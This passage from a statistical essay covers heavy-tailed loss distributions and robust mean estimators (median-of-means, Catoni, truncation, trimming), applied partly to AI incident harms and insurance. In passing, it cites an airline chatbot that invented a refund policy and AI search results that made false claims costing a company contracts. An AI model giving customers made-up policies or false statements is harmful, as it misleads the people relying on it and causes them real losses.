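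These differences matter because a Pareto loss above a threshold averages α/(α − 1) times the threshold. The average is 26 times the threshold if α is 1.04, about 5 times if α is 1.24, and 2.6 times if α is 1.61. The study's argument for its own algorithm is that the other two methods overestimate the far tail at the 10,000-euro threshold. This is reasonable for these data, but an analyst with only a few hundred losses could not have compared the methods this way.

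A tail that seems to get lighter at higher thresholds may not follow a power law. The main alternative is the log-normal distribution, which can resemble a power law over a limited range. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) models the cost of each cyber incident as log-normal, but acknowledges that this understates the extreme tail.

The French data support that concession. If the log-normal fitted to the ordinary complaints also described the largest ones, the Hill estimates would be about 1.7 above 10,000 euros and 2.7 above 160,000. The actual estimates are 1.04 and 1.61, so the tail is considerably heavier than that of this log-normal. But the estimates rise with the threshold, as they would for a log-normal, whereas under an exact power law they would stay constant.

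Small samples make it even harder to choose between the two. Henderson and colleagues call a power law plausible if more than a tenth of the samples simulated from it fit it worse than the real data do. Their data pass this test, but they include only about 150 events, so other heavy-tailed distributions could easily pass a similar one.

Incomplete records can also make a tail look heavier than it is. The Hill estimator uses only losses above the threshold, so missing losses affect the estimate only if they lie there. Wheatley and colleagues found that their estimate of α fell when they lowered the threshold below 20 million dollars, where many accidents probably went unreported. With the smaller losses missing, the remaining ones lie further above the threshold on average, which raises the average logarithm and lowers the estimate.

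The same bias can affect large losses. Suppose the chance that a loss of size x enters the record grows like x^b. The recorded losses then have a tail index of α − b instead of α, for as long as the chance keeps growing. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to enter the record, b is about 0.3, and a true α of 1.2 will look like 0.9. This bias could be serious in the data of Malavasi and colleagues, who could use less than 3 percent of their events, since public sources may well be more likely to report a figure for a spectacular loss than for a minor one. The French complaints come directly from victims, which may partly explain their lighter tail, although losses to individuals may also differ from losses to companies.

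Simple errors in the recorded amounts also matter, because a falsely large amount falls in the part of the sample that the estimator uses. The French researchers checked the 1,100 largest amounts by hand. The most common error was a missing decimal point, which could turn a loss of 500.00 euros into one of 50,000.

Finally, the process that generates the losses can change. Before 1980, the median nuclear accident above 20 million dollars cost 283 million, and the probability of larger losses fell roughly exponentially with their size. After 1980, the median was 77 million, but the tail was much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety reforms after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. More complete reporting of small accidents may explain part of the lower median. Either way, a tail index fitted to both periods together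 would not describe the losses in either period.

### Severity ratings for AI incidents

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. The ratings are ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unspecified amount.

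The same counts are therefore compatible with very different tails. About 1 incident in 150 has the top rating. If each step from 1 to 5 meant ten times the harm, the top rating would begin at 10,000 times the lowest, and α would be ln 150 / ln 10,000, or about 0.54. If each step tripled the harm, α would be about 1.1, and if each step doubled it, about 1.8. An α of 0.54 implies an infinite mean, while the other two values imply a finite one.

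Even a rule for converting ratings into money would leave the top category open-ended. The International Nuclear Event Scale, for example, runs from 1 to 7, and each level is supposed to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Wheatley and colleagues found that financial damage grew only about 2.7 times per level. On that relationship Fukushima should have scored 10.6, but the scale stops at 7. It therefore omits differences between the worst events, which a tail index depends on.

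Ratings are still useful because they can rank harms without putting a price on them. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that exact scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, and cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently.

Giudici and colleagues also calculate indices of how strongly the ratings cluster in a few severity levels. These indices do not measure the tail of the losses, since a high value can mean that nearly all incidents received the same mild rating. Environmental harm has the highest values, even though its direct ratings are mostly low.

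### Why AI losses might have heavy tails

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), researchers and insurance specialists argue that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use while the largest financial losses are rising. They estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent over the period. They warn that these data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

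Trout and colleagues' evidence on severity consists of individual cases. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in AI-generated search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies have followed, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They add that AI systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that some models can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

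The largest recorded loss can rise without the tail getting heavier. The largest of n Pareto losses is typically about n^(1/α), so if the number of incidents quadruples, the typical largest loss grows fourfold at α = 1 and about 2.5-fold at α = 1.5. The jump from a refund to tens of millions is much larger, but Trout and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, and the damages a plaintiff claims are not yet an established loss. The incident counts are rough measurements, while the claim that the tail is getting heavier is an inference from prominent cases and from what the models can do.

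The better argument is that a single defect could harm many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of deployments. In cybersecurity, a single faulty update from the company CrowdStrike caused one of the four billion-dollar events in Henderson and colleagues' data. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes of up to about 50 billion dollars, and almost none for larger ones such as AI-enabled bioterrorism.

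They conclude only that AI losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the extremes. Estimating α directly would require many large losses from similar systems, but they say the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. By the time an insurer had collected a hundred large losses, its customers would probably have stopped using the systems that caused them.

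*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect heavy tails. In its model, an AI system's state depends on a randomly varying quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of an attack. The system stays near a safe state and causes no loss until that quantity crosses a critical threshold. It then jumps to a distant state, and the loss depends on how far it jumps. Perrier argues that the resulting losses have a Pareto-like tail.

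Whether they do depends on how the loss changes beyond the threshold, and the paper treats two different cases together. Let v be how far the controlling quantity exceeds the threshold. In one case, the loss is proportional to v^(−γ) for some positive γ, so it becomes enormous when v is close to zero. The loss exceeds x only if v is smaller than a multiple of x^(−1/γ). If v is about equally likely to take any small value, the probability of this is proportional to x^(−1/γ), so the losses have a power-law tail with α = 1/γ, for the same reason that 1/U has one when U is uniform. But this case requires the worst harm to occur when the system has barely crossed the threshold, which seems an odd assumption for most accidents.

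If the loss is instead proportional to v^γ, as in the paper's main worked example, it grows as the system moves further past the threshold. The loss then has a power-law tail only if v already has one. If v follows an exponential distribution, the loss is also exponential, and so light-tailed, when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the loss is heavy-tailed, but all its moments are finite. Perrier acknowledges that the tail depends on the distribution of the controlling quantity, and leaves open what that quantity would be in a real AI system. The model describes conditions under which AI losses would be heavy-tailed, but it contains no evidence that they hold.

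Nuclear accidents provide some evidence that such thresholds exist elsewhere. Wheatley and colleagues examined 15 accidents that released substantial amounts of radiation. Eleven fit a Pareto law, but the other four released far more than it predicts and form a separate cluster, which suggests that an accident can run out of control beyond a certain point. A statistical test supports a separate regime (p = 0.04), though 15 accidents is a small sample. Two of the four, Three Mile Island and the 1957 Kyshtym explosion in the Soviet Union, did not cause comparably large financial damage.

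## The median-of-means estimator

Many recorded harms seem to have tails heavy enough to make an average of a few thousand losses unreliable. Median-of-means is a small change to the average that limits the influence of extreme values. It splits the n losses at random into k blocks of equal size m = n/k, averages the losses in each block, and takes the median of the k averages. It equals the sample average when k = 1 and the sample median when k = n.

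*Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to Nemirovsky and Yudin's 1983 work on optimization with random data. Computer scientists also arrived at it, among them Valiant, Vazirani and Jerrum (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*. Alon, Matias and Szegedy (2002), in *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments*, used it to estimate how unevenly the items in a long data stream are distributed, without storing the stream. Their algorithm generates random quantities whose expected value is the answer, averages them in groups, and returns the median of the group averages. They could generate as many of these quantities as they needed and had proved a limit on the variance, but a company that reviews an AI agent's actions has a fixed number of losses and usually doesn't know σ.

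Suppose experts review 15 actions, and somebody omits a decimal point, so that a loss of 3.00 dollars enters the record as 300.

| Block | Recorded losses | Block average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 300, 2 | 101 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |

The sample average is 22.4, but it would be 2.6 without the mistake. From smallest to largest, the block averages are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 101, so the median is 3. It would still be 3 if the false entry were 3 million. Correcting the entry lowers both the third block's average and the median to 2, so the mistake has only a small effect on the median. The median would become extreme only if at least three of the five blocks contained an extreme value. If the 300-dollar loss were real, the estimate would still be 3 and would leave out most of the harm in the sample.

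### The error bound

In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) give a short proof that median-of-means achieves a sub-Gaussian error. The proof assumes only that the losses are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance σ².

The average of a block has variance σ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that it lies more than 2σ/√m from the mean is at most

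(σ²/m) / (4σ²/m) = 1/4.

We call a block bad if its average differs from the true mean by more than 2σ/√m. If the median of the block averages is too high by more than this amount, then so is every average above it, and at least half the blocks are bad. The same holds if the median is too low by more than this amount, since every average below it is also too low.

Different blocks contain different losses, so whether one block is bad is independent of whether the others are. The expected number of bad blocks is at most k/4, and the median fails only if there are at least k/2, which is at least k/4 more than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of k independent events that occur exceeds its expected value by tk or more with probability at most e^(−2kt²). Here t = 1/4, so the median fails with probability at most e^(−k/8).

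Choosing k = ⌈8 log(1/δ)⌉ makes this probability at most δ. (The logarithm is natural, and the brackets mean rounding up.) Since m = n/k, the tolerance 2σ/√m equals 2σ√(k/n). Apart from rounding, the error is therefore at most

σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality only to show that each block's mean is accurate with probability at least 3/4. The median of these means is almost certain to be accurate because there are many blocks. The table compares the guarantees in units of σ/√n.

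| δ | Blocks | Median-of-means | Sample average, by Chebyshev | Sample average on bell-curve data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37 | 12 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 0.000001 | 111 | 21 | 1,000 | 4.9 |

At δ = 0.01, the sample average has a slightly better guarantee than median-of-means. Median-of-means has the better guarantee when δ is below about 0.006. In the Pareto example with α = 3, after 1,000 actions and at δ = 10⁻⁶, the error bound is 0.58 for median-of-means and 27 for the sample average.

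On well-behaved data, median-of-means does much better than its guarantee but somewhat worse than the sample average. Lugosi and Mendelson report Minsker and Strawn's result that, if the losses have a finite third moment and the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n, the error is approximately normal for large n, with variance πσ²/(2n). Median-of-means then needs about 57 percent more data to match the sample average's accuracy.

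### Choosing the number of blocks

The guarantee is little help in choosing k, because different proofs give similar error bounds with values of k that differ by a factor of up to about eight. At δ = 0.000001, the proof above uses 111 blocks and gives an error bound of 21σ/√n. Devroye and colleagues' proof uses 14 blocks and, apart from rounding, gives 20σ/√n. Alon and colleagues required each average to be accurate with probability 7/8 instead of 3/4. Combining that requirement with a sharper bound than Hoeffding's gives 34 blocks and an error bound of about 16σ/√n.

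Orenstein (2019), in *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means*, criticizes the lack of guidance on choosing k and adds that the estimate depends on the order of the data. In the 15-action example, swapping the 3 in the second block with the 1 in the third changes the estimate from 3 to 2.33. Orenstein's alternative draws many sets of random weights, computes a weighted average of the whole sample with each set, and takes the median of the results. It had a smaller mean squared error than the sample average in all 30 simulation settings, but also a larger bias.

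That bias matters for harms because it is usually downward. When losses have a long right tail, the average of a small block is more likely to fall below the mean than above it, so the median of these averages is too low. For Pareto losses with α = 3, the estimate centres on 1.5 with one large block but on 1.26 if every loss is its own block. This is a reason to prefer a few large blocks.

But a fixed small k cannot give a sub-Gaussian error at very small δ. With five blocks, the median is off by more than cσ/√m only if at least three blocks are. Each block is off by that much with probability at most 1/c², and there are 10 ways to choose three blocks, so the median fails with probability at most 10/c⁶. With any fixed number of blocks, the bound on the failure probability falls only as a power of the error. For δ = 0.000001, the five-block bound gives an error of 33σ/√n, far below 1,000σ/√n.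 Making δ a million times smaller multiplies this error by ten, to 328σ/√n. If k grows with log(1/δ) instead, the error rises only from 21σ/√n to 30σ/√n. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) derives the general form of this bound, including for infinite variance.

The analyst therefore has to choose δ before computing the estimate. Two analysts who want different levels of confidence will report different estimates from the same data.

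### No single estimator for every δ

A cleverer estimator might seem able to avoid this choice. Devroye and colleagues proved that none can if the only assumption is finite variance. Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified version of the theorem. They call an estimator L-sub-Gaussian at δ if its error is at most Lσ√(log(2/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For every L of at least 50 and every n, no estimator is L-sub-Gaussian for all finite-variance distributions at both

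δ₁ = 1/(2e√(L³ + 1)) and δ₂ = 2e^(−L⁴/4).

With L = 50, δ₁ is about 1 in 1,900, but δ₂ is less than 1 in 10^600,000. Lugosi and Mendelson say that these values have no special importance. The simplified theorem does not rule out a single estimator that works at both 0.01 and 0.000001.

The proof relies on two distributions that can produce the same record. Suppose a review finds 10 catastrophes. The probability of finding exactly 10 is about 1 in 8 if reviews of this size contain 10 on average, and about 1 in 10 million if they contain one. Once the count is known, the positions of the catastrophes in the record give no further information about the rate. An estimator designed for ordinary confidence should report a rate close to 10 per review. One designed to fail less than once in a billion reviews should report a lower rate, because the true rate might be 1, in which case σ and the permitted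 error would both be smaller. At much larger counts, no single estimate can meet both confidence requirements.

Knowing σ roughly would rule out one of the two explanations. Devroye and colleagues show that a single estimator can cover a wide range of δ if the analyst knows σ to within a constant factor. The estimator computes a median-of-means interval for δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Starting from the widest interval, it adds narrower ones as long as they all overlap, then returns the midpoint of the overlap. The error bound grows in proportion to the uncertainty about σ, so the method helps little with rare harms, where σ depends mostly on losses the analyst has not seen.

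If the losses have a finite third moment, the analyst can also avoid choosing δ in advance. Under Minsker and Strawn's result, setting k to a constant multiple of √n gives a sub-Gaussian error for every δ down to about e^(−c√n), where c is a constant. The multiple depends on how large the third moment is relative to σ³. Pareto losses have a finite third moment only when α is above 3, and in the two-valued example the theorem applies only to blocks of more than 40,000 actions.

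### Infinite variance

Median-of-means also works when the variance is infinite, provided that a moment of order 1 + ε is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. Let v be the expected value of |X − μ|^(1+ε), where μ is the mean. *Bandits with heavy tail* applies its bound for the sample average to each block, in place of Chebyshev's inequality: a block average is too high by more than η with probability at most 3v/(m^ε η^(1+ε)). Setting this to 1/4 gives

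η = (12v)^(1/(1+ε)) / m^(ε/(1+ε)).

The rest of the proof is unchanged. With k proportional to log(1/δ), the error is at most a constant times

v^(1/(1+ε)) × (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)),

and no estimator can improve on this rate in general.

The power of n is the same as for the sample average, so halving the error takes just as much extra data. But the error grows much more slowly as δ shrinks. With α = 1.5, reducing δ from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the median-of-means error by about 1.4, compared with about 22 for the sample average.

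The choice of k does not depend on ε or v, which is useful because analysts rarely know either. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (Zhao, 2026) models a broker who repeatedly sets a price for two traders whose valuations may have infinite variance. An algorithm that truncates extreme valuations must be given the order and size of a finite moment. The paper's median-of-means algorithm works without this information, and its cumulative shortfall grows at the same rate as the truncation algorithm's, up to logarithmic factors.

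This result depends on the broker seeing both valuations after every round, whatever the price. In bandit problems, learners see only the outcomes of their own choices, and Zhao notes that they provably do worse when they don't know the tail. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) proves a limit of this kind and also uses median-of-means. Even with full information, the error bound contains v, so without knowing the tail, the company can compute the estimate but not how far off it might be.

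### Changing conditions and many averages

The standard proof assumes that all losses come from one distribution, which would be false if a software update changed the agent halfway through the review. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) relaxes this assumption. It shows that large deviations from the estimator's expected value are exponentially unlikely, even when the distribution changes between observations and the blocks differ in size. The analyst still needs to show separately that this expected value is close to the mean loss.

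For a single mean with finite variance, no estimator can improve on the sample average's worst-case expected error by more than a constant factor. Median-of-means mainly makes very large errors rarer. *Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under ℓ_p Norms* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2026) shows that when many means are estimated at once, median-of-means can also reduce the expected error, if error is measured as the largest error among the estimates.

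In their example, each observation has d coordinates, all zero except for one chosen at random, which equals √d or −√d with equal probability. With n observations, where n is well below √d, the sample average is off by at least about √d/n in some coordinate. Applying median-of-means to each coordinate separately reduces the largest error to the order of √(log d/n). With a million coordinates and 100 observations, these errors are about 10 and 0.4, ignoring constant factors. Ignoring the rare large values gives the right answer here because they cancel out, making the true means zero, but rare harms do not cancel out in this way.

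### Infinite mean

When the mean is infinite, median-of-means still returns a finite number, which can look reliable. For Pareto losses with α = 0.8, the average of 100 losses has a median of about 15. If the company reviews 10,000 actions in 100 blocks of 100, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.5, so about 19 reviews in 20 would produce an estimate between 12 and 18. Anyone who repeated the review would conclude that the expected loss is about 15, although it is infinite.

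With blocks of 1,000 actions, the estimates would centre on about 29, and with blocks of 10,000 on about 55. For larger blocks they would keep growing roughly like the fourth root of the block size. Each number is a reasonable estimate of the median of an average of m losses, but not of the expected loss. More data cannot produce a single answer, because the answer depends on the analyst's choice of m.

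Recomputing the estimate with several block sizes is therefore a useful check. If the estimate keeps rising as the blocks get larger, the analyst should not report any of the values as the expected loss. But this check cannot establish whether the mean exists. With α = 1.1 the mean is finite, yet the estimate still keeps rising over any realistic range of block sizes, because so much of the expected loss comes from extremely rare losses.

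*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) handles infinite means by taking the median within each block and then averaging the medians, the reverse of median-of-means. It assumes symmetric noise, which has a well-defined centre even when the mean does not exist. If the noise exceeds y in size with probability at most y^(−α), the median of m draws lies within 4^(1/α) of the centre with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−m/8). For α = 0.8, that distance is about 5.7. Harms are not symmetric, since a loss can be a million dollars above the typical value but not a million dollars below it.

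## Catoni's estimator, truncation and trimming

At δ = 0.000001, the guarantee for median-of-means is 21σ/√n, more than four times the bell-curve error of 4.9σ/√n. Three other estimators work on individual losses instead of blocks. Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of losses far from the estimate, truncation caps losses at a threshold, and the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest losses. All three introduce some bias but reduce random error, and for harms with a long right tail the bias is usually downward.

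### Catoni's influence function

The sample average is the number y that solves

(X₁ − y) + (X₂ − y) + … + (Xₙ − y) = 0.

Each loss pulls y towards itself in proportion to its distance, so a single loss a million dollars away outweighs thousands of ordinary ones. Catoni instead solves

ψ(s(X₁ − y)) + ψ(s(X₂ − y)) + … + ψ(s(Xₙ − y)) = 0,

where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for negative x. The scale s determines which losses count as distant, roughly those more than 1/s from y.

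When x is small, 1 + x + x²/2 is almost e^x, so its logarithm is almost x. The difference is at most |x|³/6. For example, ψ(0.1) is 0.0998. When x is large, the logarithm grows slowly, from about 4 at x = 10 to about 27 at x = 1,000,000.

In the 15-action sample, the misplaced decimal point raised the sample average from 2.6 to 22.4. Catoni's estimate for the same data, with s = 0.4, is 4.3. If the false entry were 3 million instead of 300, the sample average would be about 200,000 and Catoni's estimate would be 9.2.

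Catoni's proof works for any non-decreasing ψ that lies between −log(1 − x + x²/2) and log(1 + x + x²/2). The function above is the widest choice and stays closest to the sample average. The narrowest choice stops growing at x = 1, where it equals log 2, and gives an estimate of 2.7 for either false entry. The error bound is the same for both, so the theory does not determine how much weight a real loss of 300 should get.

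### The error bound

Proofs that large errors are exponentially unlikely usually bound the expected value of e^(s(X − y)). For heavy-tailed losses this expectation is infinite, however small s is. Catoni's function avoids the problem because, for every x, e^(ψ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, whose expected value depends only on the mean and variance.

Write R(y) for the left side of Catoni's equation. The losses are independent, so the expected value of e^(R(y)) is a product of n equal factors. Since 1 + z is at most e^z, the product is at most

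exp(ns(μ − y) + ns²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2).

By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(y) < ns(μ − y) + ns²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2 + log(1/δ).

The next step is to find a y above μ at which the right side is zero. R is then negative at that y, and because R decreases as y grows, the estimate must lie below it. If we ignore the small term (μ − y)², the distance from μ to this point is

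sσ²/2 + log(1/δ)/(ns).

The first term is the price of compressing the large losses, and it grows with s. The second comes from random variation and shrinks with s. They are equal when s = √(2 log(1/δ)/(nσ²)), and their sum is then σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n). The same argument works below the mean. With the small term restored and s adjusted slightly, the error is below

√(2σ² log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided that n is greater than 2 log(1/δ).

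For large n and a total failure probability of 0.000001, this bound is 5.4σ/√n. In the Pareto example with α = 3, it is 0.15 after 1,000 actions, compared with 0.58 for median-of-means and 27 for the sample average. The proof does not assume that the losses have identical distributions, so if an update changes the agent halfway through a review, the bound still holds for the average of the expected losses, with σ² replaced by the losses' average squared distance from that value.

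No estimator can improve on the constant √2 for all distributions with finite variance, because these include normal distributions. Catoni shows that on normally distributed data, no estimator has a better worst case than the sample average, whose error approaches σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) as δ shrinks.

Catoni proposed the logarithmic form without deriving it, but van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, derive it by solving an optimization problem. They search all non-decreasing influence functions for the one whose failure probability falls fastest at a given error, and find that the best ones lie between two logarithmic curves. Their version has two adjustable parameters instead of one, which helps when the tolerated error is large compared with σ. With 40 observations, the probability that their estimate is too high by more than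 σ is at most 1 in a million, compared with about 1 in 22,000 under Catoni's bound. They also prove that no estimator can make the failure probability fall at a faster exponential rate.

Gupta, Hopkins and Price (2024) argue in *Beyond Catoni* that robust estimators are little used partly because their constants are poor, which wastes data when observations are expensive. They also study averages with several components, such as an agent's financial and physical harm. Applying Catoni's estimator in every direction and combining the results can make the error up to √2 times the bell-curve error. They prove that a method combining Catoni's estimator with trimming does better at high confidence.

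### Choosing the scale

The optimal s depends on σ, which the analyst rarely knows. With a guess σ₀ in place of σ, the two terms of the error no longer balance, and for large n their sum grows by a factor of (σ/σ₀ + σ₀/σ)/2. A guess ten times too high or too low therefore makes the bound about five times as large. A guess that is too high still gives a valid interval, but one that is ten times too low gives an interval about fifty times narrower than the theory supports.

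Catoni handles an unknown σ with a technique from Lepski, the same overlapping-intervals method that Devroye and colleagues use to cover many values of δ. The procedure builds an interval for each possible value of σ, starting with the largest. With high probability, every interval based on a σ at least as large as the true one contains the mean. These intervals therefore overlap, and the procedure continues at least as far as the interval for the true σ. The result and the mean both lie inside that interval, so they differ by at most its width.

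This roughly doubles the error bound, and requiring all the intervals to be correct at once increases it further. In Catoni's example, n is 500 and the analyst knows σ only to within a factor of 100 in either direction. With 191 candidate values, the bound at a total failure probability of 0.01 is about 0.44σ, three times the bound for known σ and about the same as Chebyshev's for the sample average. At a failure probability of 0.000001, the bound is 0.62σ, while Chebyshev's is 45σ. As with median-of-means, the analyst cannot compute these bounds, because they depend on σ.

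With an upper limit on the kurtosis, one can estimate σ and report an interval. Catoni suggests about 170 observations per unit of kurtosis to stay close to the bell-curve error at failure probabilities down to 1 in 10 billion. The two-valued example would need about 1.7 million observations. According to van Parys and Zwart, a later estimator by Lee and Valiant approaches the constant √2 without requiring σ, although its guarantee reaches that constant only in the limit of large samples.

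Catoni also tried using the sample variance in place of the true variance. In 1,000 simulated samples of 100 draws from a mixture of three bell curves, this estimate had smaller errors than the sample average at every probability level. But a tenth of the draws came from the widest curve, so a typical sample contained about ten of them. A review that contains no catastrophe has no such draws from which to estimate σ. In a more lopsided mixture, setting the scale for very high confidence made ordinary errors larger, so a smaller δ is not automatically safer.

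When the variance is infinite, *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) replaces x²/2 in the influence function with a multiple of |x|^(1+ε). Let v again be the expected value of |X − μ|^(1+ε). The error bound in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* has one term proportional to s^ε × v and another proportional to log(2/δ)/(sn). Choosing s to balance them gives the same rate as median-of-means. Van Parys and Zwart prove that the best known multiple gives the smallest possible constant at high confidence. For 1 + ε = 1.5, that constant is about 1.1, compared with about 10 in the proof for median-of-means, but the analyst has to know both ε and v.

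### Truncation at a threshold

A simpler approach is to choose a threshold u and replace every loss above it with u, or with zero, before averaging. A low threshold removes too much of the expected loss, and a high one lets single losses dominate the average again. Gradient clipping, used in training neural networks, is a similar technique.

The Pareto example with α = 1.5 has an expected loss of 3. If every loss above u counts as u, the average is too low by 2/√u on average. For a review of 1,000 actions, the results are:

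| Threshold | Bias | Standard deviation of the average | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.63 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 100 | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | −0.02 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| none | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The best threshold is between 100 and 200. In general it grows like n^(1/α), the typical size of the largest loss in the sample, so truncating there changes only a few losses. If the company kept the threshold at 100 as it collected more data, the bias would stay at 0.20.

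*A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) outlines the general argument for the version that replaces large losses by zero. Suppose the expected value of X^(1+ε) is at most B. Any loss x above u is smaller than x^(1+ε)/u^ε, so truncation removes at most B/u^ε from the expected loss. The remaining losses are at most u, and their second moment is at most B × u^(1−ε). Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded quantities, then limits the random error to about

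√(2B × u^(1−ε) × log(1/δ)/n) + u log(1/δ)/(3n).

With the threshold u = (Bn/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)), the bias and the random error are both of order B^(1/(1+ε)) × (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)), the same rate as for median-of-means. A smaller δ lowers the threshold, so an analyst who wants more confidence has to accept more bias.

A truncated mean depends on where zero is on the loss scale, as *Bandits with heavy tail* points out. If every action had an added fixed cost of 1,000 dollars, truncating at 100 dollars would make all losses identical. Whitehouse, Chugg and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* by computing a rough average from a small first part of the sample and truncating the remaining losses at a fixed distance from it. The first part can be as small as √n of the n observations, because its error has little effect once n is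 large.

Their method also works when the variance is infinite and is easy to update after each new loss. One version of the bound holds at all sample sizes at once, so a company could monitor its agent continuously and stop whenever it liked without invalidating the guarantee. Each loss may depend on earlier ones, as long as the expected loss given the past stays the same. But the analyst still needs an upper limit on a moment to set the threshold.

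### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean avoids this by taking its cut-offs from the data. It removes the j largest and j smallest observations and averages the rest. With j = 1, trimming the 15-action sample removes the false 300 and one of the 1-dollar losses, leaving an average of 2.7.

To choose j, suppose we cut off a fraction f of the distribution at each end. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excess of the largest fraction f of losses over the mean contributes at most σ√f to the mean, so the bias is at most of order σ√f. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining losses lie within about σ/√f of the mean, so Bernstein's inequality includes an error term of order (σ/√f) × log(1/δ)/n. These two bounds are equal when f = log(1/δ)/n, and both are then of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n).

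The number of observations to remove at each end is therefore about log(1/δ), whatever σ and n are. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, use log(4/δ), rounded up, which is 6 for δ = 0.01 and 16 for δ = 0.000001. They prove that the trimmed mean then has sub-Gaussian error for every distribution with finite variance. Once the two cut-offs are fixed, the observations between them behave like independent draws from a bounded distribution, so Bernstein's inequality applies.

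Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant that uses half the data to set the cut-offs and caps the losses in the other half. With n losses in each half, the error is at most 9σ√(log(8/δ)/n). This guarantee is weaker than the one for median-of-means, even before accounting for the variant's use of 2n losses instead of n.

Oliveira and colleagues obtain a constant close to √2 if a moment of order slightly above 2 is finite. Under that assumption, a single j also works for a range of δ, which is impossible with finite variance alone. These results need enormous samples. If the fourth moment is finite and j is 16, their condition for using one j requires at least 100 trillion observations. They acknowledge that the constants in their sharper bounds are too large to be practically meaningful. The theorems are therefore better evidence about the large-sample limit than about a review of 10,000 actions.

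For harms, removing equal numbers of losses from both ends removes more loss from the top than from the bottom. In a review of 1,000 actions with j = 6, the trimmed mean centres on about 1.46 instead of the true mean of 1.5 when α = 3, and on about 2.5 instead of 3 when α = 1.5. The six smallest losses are all close to 1 dollar, and removing the six largest causes most of the shortfall.

### Comparison and corrupted data

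The table compares the estimators for losses with finite variance. The constant multiplies σ√(log(1/δ)/n) in the error bound, ignoring constants inside the logarithm and terms that vanish for large n. All four estimators also require choosing δ.

| Estimator | Must be known | Constant | Computation | Corrupted share covered by proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median-of-means | nothing further | 5.7 | block averages and a median | up to 40 percent |
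| Catoni's estimator | σ or an upper bound | 1.4 | repeated passes through the data | up to 36 percent |
| Truncation around a rough average | an upper bound on σ | 3.3 | one pass, easy to update | depends on the threshold |
| Trimmed mean | nothing further | 12.7, or close to 1.4 in very large samples | sorting | 13 percent in earlier work, almost half in Oliveira and colleagues |

The constant of 12.7 counts both halves of the data in Lugosi and Mendelson's variant. The first two percentages in the last column, and the 13 percent, come from *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025), which assumes that an adversary inspects the sample and then changes a fraction c of it. The percentages are the limits of particular proofs, so an estimator does not necessarily fail beyond them. The analyst also has to prepare for the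 corruption by using more than 2cn blocks in median-of-means, so that the adversary cannot spoil half of them, or by removing an extra cn observations at each end in the trimmed mean.

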